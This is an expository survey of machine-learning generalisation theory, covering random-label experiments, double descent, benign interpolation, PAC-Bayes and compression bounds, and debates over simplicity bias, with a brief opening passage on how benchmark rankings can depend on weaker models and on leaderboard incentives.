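Benchmarks for language models also combine many tasks, and the ranking of the best models can then depend on which weaker models are included. If a benchmark ranks models by their average place across three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them, A ranks first when only these two are compared. If two weaker models are added that come last on those two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's places become 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1. B then ranks above A, although neither model has changed.

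By October 2026 Hardt had published a book on the subject and considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). One concern is that developers now have much more to gain from a high rank. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a benchmark as a game in which developers decide how much of their later training to devote to raising their leaderboard scores. If some devote more than others, a weaker model can rank above a stronger one. The Ladder does not prevent this, because training on the test task can raise a model's true accuracy on that task without making it better at anything else.

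## Neural networks that fit random labels and still predict well (2016–2020)

In 1995, Breiman asked why networks with so many weights do not overfit. The question was still open twenty years later, when networks had grown far larger. One common answer was that training reaches only a small part of the functions a network can express, so its capacity in practice is low. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training networks on data with random labels, which left no relationship between inputs and labels to learn.

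### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. Such labels carry no information about new images, so test accuracy should be about 10%. They then trained four networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million weights each. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were fully connected, so each unit received every output of the previous layer. The team also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy.

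The table gives accuracies in percent. The random-label results are for training without regularisers.

| Network | Test, true labels, regularisers on | Test, true labels, regularisers off | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.1 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.2 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.4 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
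| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.4 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception on ImageNet | 77.8 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

With true labels and no regularisers, every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training examples. The networks also fitted random labels with the same training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They fitted random labels even when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels.

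The regularisers were weight decay, data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images) and, on ImageNet, dropout, which switches off random units during training. Turning them all off lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the small Inception network and 18 for the ImageNet network. The ImageNet network still reached 59.8%, about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. Most of the benefit on ImageNet came from data augmentation, which alone brought accuracy back to 73.0%.

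Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation often improves a network's predictions but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good ones.

### What the experiment rules out

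Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out why these results count against the capacity explanation.

1. With random labels, the true error on CIFAR-10 is 90% whatever model training produces.
2. If training could reach only a class of models with low capacity, uniform convergence would keep the training error close to the true error, at around 90%.
3. The training error was close to zero, so the models that training can reach have high capacity.
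4. The same network, trained in the same way on true labels, can reach the same models. Low capacity therefore cannot explain why it predicts well.

The argument also applies to better capacity measures. A guarantee that depends only on the class of models and the number of examples must hold for both true and random labels, so it must allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy. With true labels and no regularisers, the gap was 14 points for the small Inception network and 48 for the network with three hidden layers. Both networks have about 1.7 million weights and fit random labels perfectly, so their capacity does not explain the difference.

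Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each, using only 2n + d weights. They project the examples onto a line so that each has its own position, and give each example a hidden unit that switches on just before it. They then set the output weights from left to right. Each new unit affects only the examples to its right, so its weight can be chosen to give the next example the required label. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28×28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network tested.

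These results are consistent with the theorems of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, because a method without a guarantee for every distribution can still do well on photographs. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular trained model, such as Bartlett's 1998 bound based on the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that Bartlett's bound does not cover the type of unit in their networks.

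The puzzle also arises with other methods. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a linear method that reproduced every training label exactly. It got only 1.2% of the test digits wrong, and adding a penalty on large coefficients did not help. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, fits all the CIFAR-10 training labels even when some are wrong, as a neural network does. Its test accuracy also declines gradually, like a network's, as the number of wrong labels rises.

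### Double descent

According to the classical bias-variance trade-off, enlarging a class of models eventually makes predictions worse. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) enlarged model classes past the interpolation threshold, the point at which a class first becomes large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

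In one experiment they computed random features (fixed random functions of the pixels) for 10,000 MNIST digits and fitted the features' coefficients by least squares. When many sets of coefficients fitted perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-norm solution). As they added features, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the predictions were useless, and then fell again to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent.

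Test error for a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, peaked at about 40,000 weights (only about 50 hidden units), or one weight for each combination of example and class. The same calculation for ImageNet suggests a threshold of around a billion weights. Many ImageNet networks had fewer, so Belkin and colleagues thought the classical curve might still describe them.

Physicists had seen the second descent thirty years earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments on artificial data by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 and a theoretical result by Opper and colleagues in 1990. In 2000, Duin published very similar curves for real data. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the pattern because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs, or used regularisation, which flattens the peak.

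Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern deep networks. They trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 after mislabelling 15% of the training images. Test error peaked at about the smallest width that could fit the training set. With the original labels, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100.

Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during the training of a single large network. More data sometimes made predictions worse. For translation networks of certain sizes, test loss was higher with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the networks could only just fit the larger set.

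To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero. This complexity increases with both training time and model size. They proposed that increasing it reduces test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two are close. The proposal is hard to refute because they could not say how close the two must be, and they chose the cut-off for "close to zero" by rule of thumb.

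Many developers never see the peak, which OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes as occurring when people use neither early stopping nor regularisation. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### The peak in linear regression

For linear regression, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the whole curve. Suppose there are n examples and p inputs, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs, with true coefficients β, plus noise of variance σ². Fitting the noise adds an expected error on new cases of

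σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2, and

σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2.

In between, the expected error is infinite. The first formula is the sum of the two terms given in the section on shrinkage.

When the number of inputs (p) is close to the number of examples (n), only one set of coefficients fits the sample. Some combination of the inputs hardly varies in the sample, so fitting the noise takes very large coefficients, which cause large errors on new cases where that combination does vary. With many more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the method can select one that spreads the noise over many small coefficients.

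Extra inputs also add bias. With n = 100 examples and p = 1,000 inputs, the data determine only the part of β that lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. On average this loses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal, so the bias term is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients.

The table uses n = 100 and ‖β‖² = 5σ². All errors are in units of σ² and exclude the noise in the new outcomes. In the "concentrated" case, only the first 50 inputs affect the outcome. In the "spread" case, all 1,000 inputs matter equally on average, and the effects of inputs left out of the model act as extra noise.

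| Inputs used, p | Noise term | Bias term, concentrated | Total, concentrated | Total, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 10.6 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 0 | 23.75 | 135.7 |
| 105 | 25.00 | 0.24 | 25.24 | 141.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Going from 105 inputs to 1,000 removes nearly all the damage from noise, but bias offsets part of the gain. In the concentrated case, someone who knew which 50 inputs mattered would do much better using only those. In the spread case, using all 1,000 is best. But predicting zero for everyone gives an error of 5, so a model with an error of 4.61 has learned very little, despite the second descent.

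The formulas also show that more data can increase the error. With 105 inputs in the concentrated case, the total error is 3.5 with 50 examples and 25.2 with 100.

Mei and Montanari, in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019), found that a penalty on large coefficients eliminates double descent in random-feature models when the penalty is set to the best strength.

### Measuring capacity differently

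Curth and colleagues, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), suggest that the second descent may come from counting parameters the wrong way. They argue that for several of the methods Belkin and colleagues studied, the curve becomes U-shaped again when the horizontal axis shows the effective number of parameters. With random forests, for example, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in each tree and then, once the trees fitted the data, the number of trees they averaged. Averaging makes predictions smoother, so it is odd to count it as added capacity.

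The regression table can illustrate the idea. Fitting p coefficients by ordinary least squares adds an average variance of pσ²/n to predictions at the training inputs, so multiplying that variance by n/σ² recovers p. Multiplying the variance at new inputs by the same factor gives effective counts of 102, 2,375, 2,500 and 11 for the four rows. From the lowest count to the highest, the errors in the concentrated case are 4.61, 1.02, 23.75 and 25.24, which form a U-shaped curve.

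This makes the curve less mysterious, but a count calculated from the variance is necessarily high where the variance is high. Someone deciding whether to add features still needs to know that the error may rise and then fall. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the objection does not address deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues did not use a parameter count for deep networks either, and error still peaked where their measure matched the number of examples.

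### When fitting the noise does little harm

The regression example lost most of its signal because all 1,000 inputs varied equally. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when a minimum-norm model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as the best linear model. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" normally implies worse predictions.

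The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions, meaning uncorrelated combinations of them. Sort the directions by variance, largest first. Let k be the smallest number that must be set aside before the total variance of the rest is at least a constant times n times the largest variance among them. These k directions are the strong ones and the rest are weak. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds an error of

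σ²(k/n + n/R),

where R is the squared sum of the weak variances divided by the sum of their squares. If the weak variances are all equal, R is simply the number of weak directions. Interpolation is therefore harmless under three conditions:

- There are far fewer strong directions than examples.
- There are far more weak directions than examples, with R much larger than n.
- The total variance, divided by the largest single variance, is small compared with n. Otherwise the model loses too much of the signal.

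Suppose there are 100 examples, five strong inputs with variance 1 that carry all the signal, and 10,000 irrelevant weak inputs with variance 0.001. Then k/n is 0.05, n/R is 0.01, and the total variance is 15, well below the number of examples. With ‖β‖² = 5σ² as before, the total added error is about 0.1σ² by an approximate calculation. The model stores each example's noise mainly in that example's own pattern of weak inputs. A new case has an almost unrelated pattern, so the stored noise barely affects its prediction.

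Replacing the 10,000 weak inputs with 200 that have the same total variance reduces R to 200 and raises the added error to about σ². The earlier example with 1,000 equal inputs failed the third condition because its total variance was 1,000.

These conditions are hard to meet when the distribution stays fixed and the sample grows. For example, if the variances fall off roughly as a power of their rank, only a very narrow range of decay rates meets them. Harmless interpolation is much more common when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample. Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, but even their features do not satisfy the theorem's independence assumption.

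### Benign, tempered and catastrophic fits

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that when networks are trained to fit every label, the fit is usually not benign. They classify methods by how the true error behaves as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. The fit is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher but still useful value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, if predictions end up no better than guessing.

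One tempered method gives each new case the label of its nearest training example. Suppose a clear rule determines the correct labels, but someone has flipped 20% of the training labels. With enough data, the nearest example almost always has the same correct label as the new case, but its recorded label is wrong 20% of the time, so the method's error stays at 20% however much data is added. A majority vote among several neighbours, with the number of neighbours growing slowly as the data grows, would bring the error down to zero, but it would no longer fit every training label.

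Models at the interpolation threshold typically predict new data very poorly, as did the order-20 polynomial that passed through 21 noisy points in the section on error bounds. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows that polynomials with more coefficients than data points can predict well again if the fitting method is biased towards low-order terms.

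Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, after flipping some of the training labels. When the networks fitted every label, their error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels. More training data did not remove this error, though it would have if the fit were benign. Across their classification experiments, the increase in error was about equal to the share of flipped labels, as it is for the nearest-neighbour method.

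Early stopping largely prevented this. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped at the best moment approached zero error as the training set grew, even when many labels were wrong. In another experiment, a network learning a constant from noisy outcomes came close to the best possible predictions early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the noise, and never recovered.

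Nakkiran and colleagues found that some networks recovered with longer training, occasionally reaching a lower error than at the first minimum, so stopping early is not always best. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, few of which are wrong. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most, and left open whether networks that fit every label could be benign or catastrophic on other tasks.

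## Rival explanations of why large networks generalise (2017–2026)

A network that fits noisy labels perfectly can still predict well, but its training error is then no guide to how well. Suppose the labels contain so much noise that even the best possible model has a true error of q. A model that fits these labels perfectly has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, so its generalisation gap is at least q, however many examples there are. This rules out, for such models, guarantees like those of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, in which the bound on the gap shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that any bound on the gap must be vacuous for such models, which is too strong, since a guarantee of at most 10% error would still be useful if q were 5%.

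Most explanations proposed since 2017 assume that, of the many models that fit the training data, a network is more likely to learn some than others. They differ on what causes this tendency and why it suits real data.

### Bounds that grow with the data

After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to keep uniform convergence as an explanation of generalisation by applying it only to the networks that training reaches. Their bounds used the size of the weights, or the weights' distance from their random initial values, instead of the number of weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested such bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They used networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on MNIST digits until the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a wide margin.

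As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew roughly in proportion to m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore divided the test error by 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by 4.8. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values with more examples to fit. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

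Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no refinement of this kind can work. In a simplified version of their example, each trained model is right almost everywhere but wrong at the mirror images of its own training examples.

1. Every sample S has a mirror image S′ that is just as likely to be drawn.
2. The model trained on S gets almost all new cases right, but gets every example in S′ wrong.
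3. Uniform convergence has to cover every model that training could return. When S′ is the sample drawn, it must therefore cover the model trained on S, which has an error of 100% on S′ and a true error close to zero.
4. The margin must therefore be nearly 100 percentage points, although every model in the class predicts well.

The proof covers particular linear models and networks without explicit regularisation, so uniform convergence may still work elsewhere. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) derived a bound for networks with one hidden layer. It multiplies the distance each hidden unit's weights moved during training by the strength of that unit's connections to the output, then adds up the results. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the network's width and stayed below 100%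 for networks with far more weights than examples.

### Paying for a model's compressed size

Another approach is a version of structural risk minimisation in which each model is a class by itself and has its own margin. Before seeing any data, the researcher assigns every candidate model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. In the proof that Wilson sets out, model h may exceed its margin with a probability of at most δP(h). Setting Hoeffding's e^(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the margin. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

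L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is called the countable-hypothesis bound, because it works for any class whose members someone could list one by one.

Researchers can base a model's prior weight, P(h), on its compressed file size. If model h compresses to C bits, they can choose P so that ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The bound is then the training error plus a penalty that grows with C.

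Suppose a network trained on 1.2 million examples, about as many as in ImageNet, compresses to 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. With δ = 0.05, the three terms are 55,452 for the bits, 23 for the correction and 3 for δ. Dividing their sum by 2.4 million and taking the square root gives a penalty of 0.152, or about 15 percentage points. Without compression, a million weights of 32 bits each would take up 400 times as many bits, and the penalty would be 20 times as large, at 304 points.

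Researchers can get such a small file by training only 10,000 numbers, storing each in 8 bits, and using a fixed random formula to expand them into the full set of weights. The formula doesn't count towards the file's size, because the researchers chose it before seeing the data. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, including any mistakes added by compression.

Label noise limits this bound too. If someone flips 10% of two-class labels at random, a model that fits every label must in effect record which were flipped, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The bound's penalty is then at least about 40 percentage points however large the sample, even if the model's true error is close to 10%. A model that ignores the flips has a training error of 10% but needs no such record, so its guarantee can be much better.

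PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1998, reduce the penalty by not storing each weight exactly. Training produces a distribution Q of networks, for example the trained weights plus random noise, and the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures the information needed to get from P to Q, replaces ln(1/P(h)) in the penalty. Suppose P for one weight is a standard normal distribution and the weight's trained value is 1. If the network tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in this weight, the weight adds 3.3 bits to the penalty instead of 32.

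### Guarantees beside measured errors

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute a non-vacuous bound on the error on unseen data for a network with many more weights than training examples. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained bounds by compressing networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained randomised networks to minimise such a bound, and Bazinet and colleagues (2026) compared a network with a substitute that was easier to bound. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with its own.

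| Dataset | Work | Test error | Guarantee | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | 2.5 | 17 | Randomised network |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 46 | Compressed network |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | 1.4 | 2.3 | Randomised network |
| MNIST | Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | 11.6 | Compressed network |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues, 2026 | 0.6 | 2.6 | Ordinary network |
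| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | 5.8 | 17.4 | Ordinary network |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues, 2026 | 4.3 | 12.4 | Ordinary network |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues, 2026 | 19.4 | 44.6 | Ordinary network |

For CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues list a guarantee of 58.2% from the 2022 work by Lotfi and colleagues, while Wilson cites 16.6% from the same work. The lower figure comes from using part of the training data to choose P and the rest to compute the guarantee. This is legitimate, but it makes the guarantee partly a held-out test.

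The bound of Göring and colleagues relies even more on held-out data and has no term for the weights. They train a final network on all the data and five fold networks, each on all but one of five folds. For each image in the omitted fold, they find the training images most similar to it in the network's last hidden layer and take a vote of their labels. The final network can get a new image wrong only if the vote is wrong, the vote and the fold network disagree, or the fold network and the final network disagree. On CIFAR-10 these three events occurred at rates of 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for sampling error raised the total to 12.4%.

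This guarantee is weaker than one from an ordinary test, since the Hoeffding bound with 10,000 labelled test images would give about 5.5% for the same network. The three rates are more useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues widened a network past the double-descent peak, the vote improved steadily, while its disagreement with the network rose and then fell. The peak therefore came from the final layer, which at that width made poor use of a good internal representation of the images.

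In one experiment, a training penalty pushed images of the same class apart inside the network. On photographs of house numbers, training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that these networks need to group images by class to generalise, but it does not explain why ordinary training produces such groups.

Göring and colleagues say that their method extends to distribution shift, because it gave a guaranteed upper bound of 43.0% on the error for the new ImageNet images of Recht and colleagues, where the measured error was 37.5%. But they used labelled images from the new set to compute the bound, so the result is not evidence that the method works on a target distribution without labels. The gap between the bound and the measured error was 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 on the original ImageNet images, and they attribute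 the wider gap to the harder setting. By their own formula, evaluating on only about 2,000 images instead of 10,000 is enough to account for it.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its usual loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into each prediction. With 50,000 possible tokens and a share of 1%, the loss cannot exceed 22.3 bits.

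The first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models covered models with up to nearly a billion weights. A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees a lower loss than uniform guessing, which is a low standard. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound of 15 bits would qualify even if the model's measured loss were 4 bits. The bounds also relied on compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text.

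*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) extended the bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a model used in practice. Earlier bounds treated each document as one example, because tokens within a document are not independent. The new bounds treat each token as an example and compare its loss with the expected loss given the preceding text. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the same penalty then allows a compressed model file 1,000 times larger. However, the guarantee applies to new continuations of the training texts and does not directly cover new documents.

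*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studies models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of a given amount of computation. These models have a roughly constant number of weights per training token. With one weight for every 20 tokens, stored in 4 bits, the simple bound gives a penalty of about 26% of the range of the loss at every scale, so it would not explain why larger models generalise better. The paper's bound improves with scale because larger models' losses vary less from token to token, and their accuracy falls less when their weights are stored less precisely.

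### A soft preference for simplicity

Wilson argues that existing theory already covered large networks, but that people had looked at the wrong part of it. The VC dimension penalises a class for every labelling it can produce, whereas the countable-hypothesis bound penalises only the model chosen. A researcher can therefore use a very flexible class, as long as the method favours simple models when they fit the data.

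His main example is a high-order polynomial whose penalty on each term grows with the power of x, so it uses high powers only when the data require them. On three curves of differing complexity, with 10 to 100 training examples, a 15th-order version did at least as well as an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and a parabola.

Nobody deliberately gives neural networks this kind of penalty, so Wilson needs evidence that they have an implicit inductive bias, a preference that nobody designed. He cites findings that, after training, larger networks compress to smaller files than smaller networks do. Lotfi and colleagues found the same for language models in 2023. One possible reason is that larger networks have relatively more settings in which the weights can change slightly without affecting the fit, and such weights can be stored with fewer digits. Wilson regards the full explanation as an open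 question.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference to test whether it matters. Their networks learned rules for seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. Each network trained on 64 of these and was tested on the other 64. Choosing at random among the 2^64 rules that fit the training set does no better than guessing, as in the no-free-lunch argument.

Networks with random weights produce simple rules far more often than complex ones, where a rule counts as simple if its list of 128 answers compresses well. In networks with one type of unit, drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakens this preference. After the same kind of training, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple target rules. They were still about 10^25 times more likely to produce the simplest rules than an average one, but this preference was too weak for them to do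 well on simple targets, because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex.

The experiment shows that the preference matters and helps only with suitable targets. It separates the effects of the network's design from those of its training less cleanly, because the wider distribution also changes where gradient descent starts.

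### How much gradient descent contributes

A rival explanation is that the training algorithm itself favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. This is easy to prove for linear models. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so starting from (0, 0), it moves along the line through (1, 2) and stops at that point, the only one on the line that fits. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares, 5 compared with 25 for (5, 0). With many examples, the same argument gives the minimum-norm solution, even though the training objective doesn't penalise large weights.

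Theorists have proved similar results for deep networks with particular combinations of loss and algorithm, but networks generalise with many different algorithms. Wilson cites Geiping and colleagues (2021), who found that computing each update from the whole training set worked nearly as well as using the usual random batches. Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

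*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) provides a theory for this result. It studies a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run it on a large network, but it is useful in a proof because it does not favour any of these settings. Suppose the network has D layers of W units, and a much smaller network, with d layers of w units, explains the data.

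1. The large network behaves like the small one if w of its units in each layer copy the small network's weights and almost ignore all the other units. This constrains about wWD weights and leaves the rest free.
2. A random setting meets these constraints with a probability of about e^(−c × wWD), where c depends on how exact the copy has to be.
3. A setting with true error ε fits n examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn).
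4. Once εn is much larger than c × wWD, settings that fit by luck are far rarer than copies of the small network. A random setting that fits will then almost certainly have a true error below ε.

In general c grows with d, so the error is at most of the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. The number of examples needed depends on wdWD. If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million weights.

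The result weakens the claim that a clever algorithm is necessary, but it does not show that gradient descent contributes nothing. It cannot explain why wider networks often predict better, because the bound gets worse as W grows. The guarantee is also weak when labels are noisy. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the error bound is on the order of W times 1%, which is far above 100% for 1,000 units. Finally, the proof assumes that a small network explains the data.

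### Noise that does not reach the test inputs

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, ask what happens to noise during training. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one example changes the prediction for another. Earlier theories treated the kernel as fixed, which is accurate only for extremely wide networks. Litman and Guo let it change, and in one of their experiments the change peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size.

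One paper divides the possible patterns of error on the training set into two groups. Training reduces errors in the "signal channel" and leaves those in the "reservoir" untouched. The paper proves that errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, because the weight changes that would let them do so are the same ones that would have reduced them in training.

Test error can then arise in two ways. A real pattern may end up in the reservoir, so the network never learns it, or noise may enter the signal channel. Litman and Guo argue that random batches limit the second problem. A real pattern pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, while the noise from different batches partly cancels. Over 10,000 steps of one unit each, consistent pushes add up to 10,000 units and random ones to only about 100. Their bound also includes noise that stays the same from batch to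 batch because the training set is finite. This noise accumulates as steadily as the signal but is smaller by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of training examples.

The theory suggests changing a weight only when the average push on it is large compared with how much that push varies between examples. Others can test this rule. Litman and Guo built it into Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and report that it made networks that memorise first and generalise later do so five times faster.

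The reservoir is less convincing as an explanation of interpolation. Litman and Guo argue that interpolation can be harmless because the reservoir holds the noise, but their exact result concerns error that remains after training. With the squared loss, a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no error left in any direction, so by their own formula its reservoir is empty. The argument applies better to networks that don't fit the training data perfectly.

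### Whether simplicity explains anything

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how most of these accounts use Occam's razor. In classical theory, a class of models with low capacity provably has a small generalisation gap. In the newer accounts, an individual model counts as simple because it has small weights or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking such a property to good prediction. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

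They argue, in part, that description length depends on the language used. Before seeing any data, a researcher could give a weight of 1/2 to one particular network with a billion random weights. Its description would then be one bit long, and its penalty with 1.2 million examples would be only 0.12 percentage points. The bound would be valid, but the network would almost certainly fit the training data no better than guessing. A language is useful only if the models with short descriptions in it also fit the data.

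Wilson replies that the choice of language makes little difference, because a program that translates between two languages takes up at most kilobytes, while the data takes up terabytes. This is reasonable for a large language model, but less so for the 10-kilobyte network above, whose guarantee depends on its small size.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A trained network's file size and training error give a guarantee about its error on unseen data that assumes only i.i.d. sampling. Wilson is right that this covers models with billions of weights. But the guarantee does not explain why a small file could fit the data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that explaining this requires an assumption about the data. Wilson states that assumption when he writes that real data, like neural networks, tend to have short descriptions. The small network in Madhow and Wang's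 proof plays the same role.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption. One is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is to study one field at a time, which makes the explanation less general but easier to check. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images share specific statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding. Teney and colleagues (2025) found that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits images but not data in tables.

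### Measures that change when the predictions do not

If a quantity explains generalisation, it should not change much when test error stays the same. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) applied this test to many of the measures that theorists compute from trained networks, including the path norm, which roughly adds up the strength of every route from input to output. They trained the same network on photographs of clothing with different algorithms and step sizes, and its test error barely changed.

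With one standard algorithm, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam and the same step size, it was around 0.1 and had no steady trend. When Adam's step size was cut to a tenth, the path norm was again between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, and it fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. This is partly because multiplying the weights by a constant doesn't change the predictions of some networks, so the weights can grow without affecting the error.

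A PAC-Bayes measure that many consider one of the most reliable was steadier, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, the clothing photographs and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors on these datasets differed greatly.

The measure that did best uses the probability P(S) that a network with random weights fits the training set S. For n training examples, the true error is at most about ln(1/P(S))/n, so the bound is lower when random networks are more likely to fit the data. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with the error as the training sets grew. Louis helped to develop it, so a test by other researchers would be valuable. The bound ignores the training algorithm, so it cannot reflect any benefit from gradient descent.

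### Experiments that could separate the explanations

All these accounts predict that networks will fail to generalise from random labels, so the original experiment cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ more for data that follow a definite but complicated rule. If networks generalise because of a bias towards simplicity, they should do badly on such data however they are trained, as Mingard and colleagues found with small networks.

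If gradient descent supplies the preference, networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data should predict much worse than trained ones. So far they have not, but researchers can run this comparison only on small problems. If the bound based on P(S) guarantees an error of at most 10% with 10,000 examples, P(S) could be as low as e^(−1,000), and a random search for weights that fit would then need about 10^434 attempts. For large networks, researchers can therefore only compare practical algorithms with one another.

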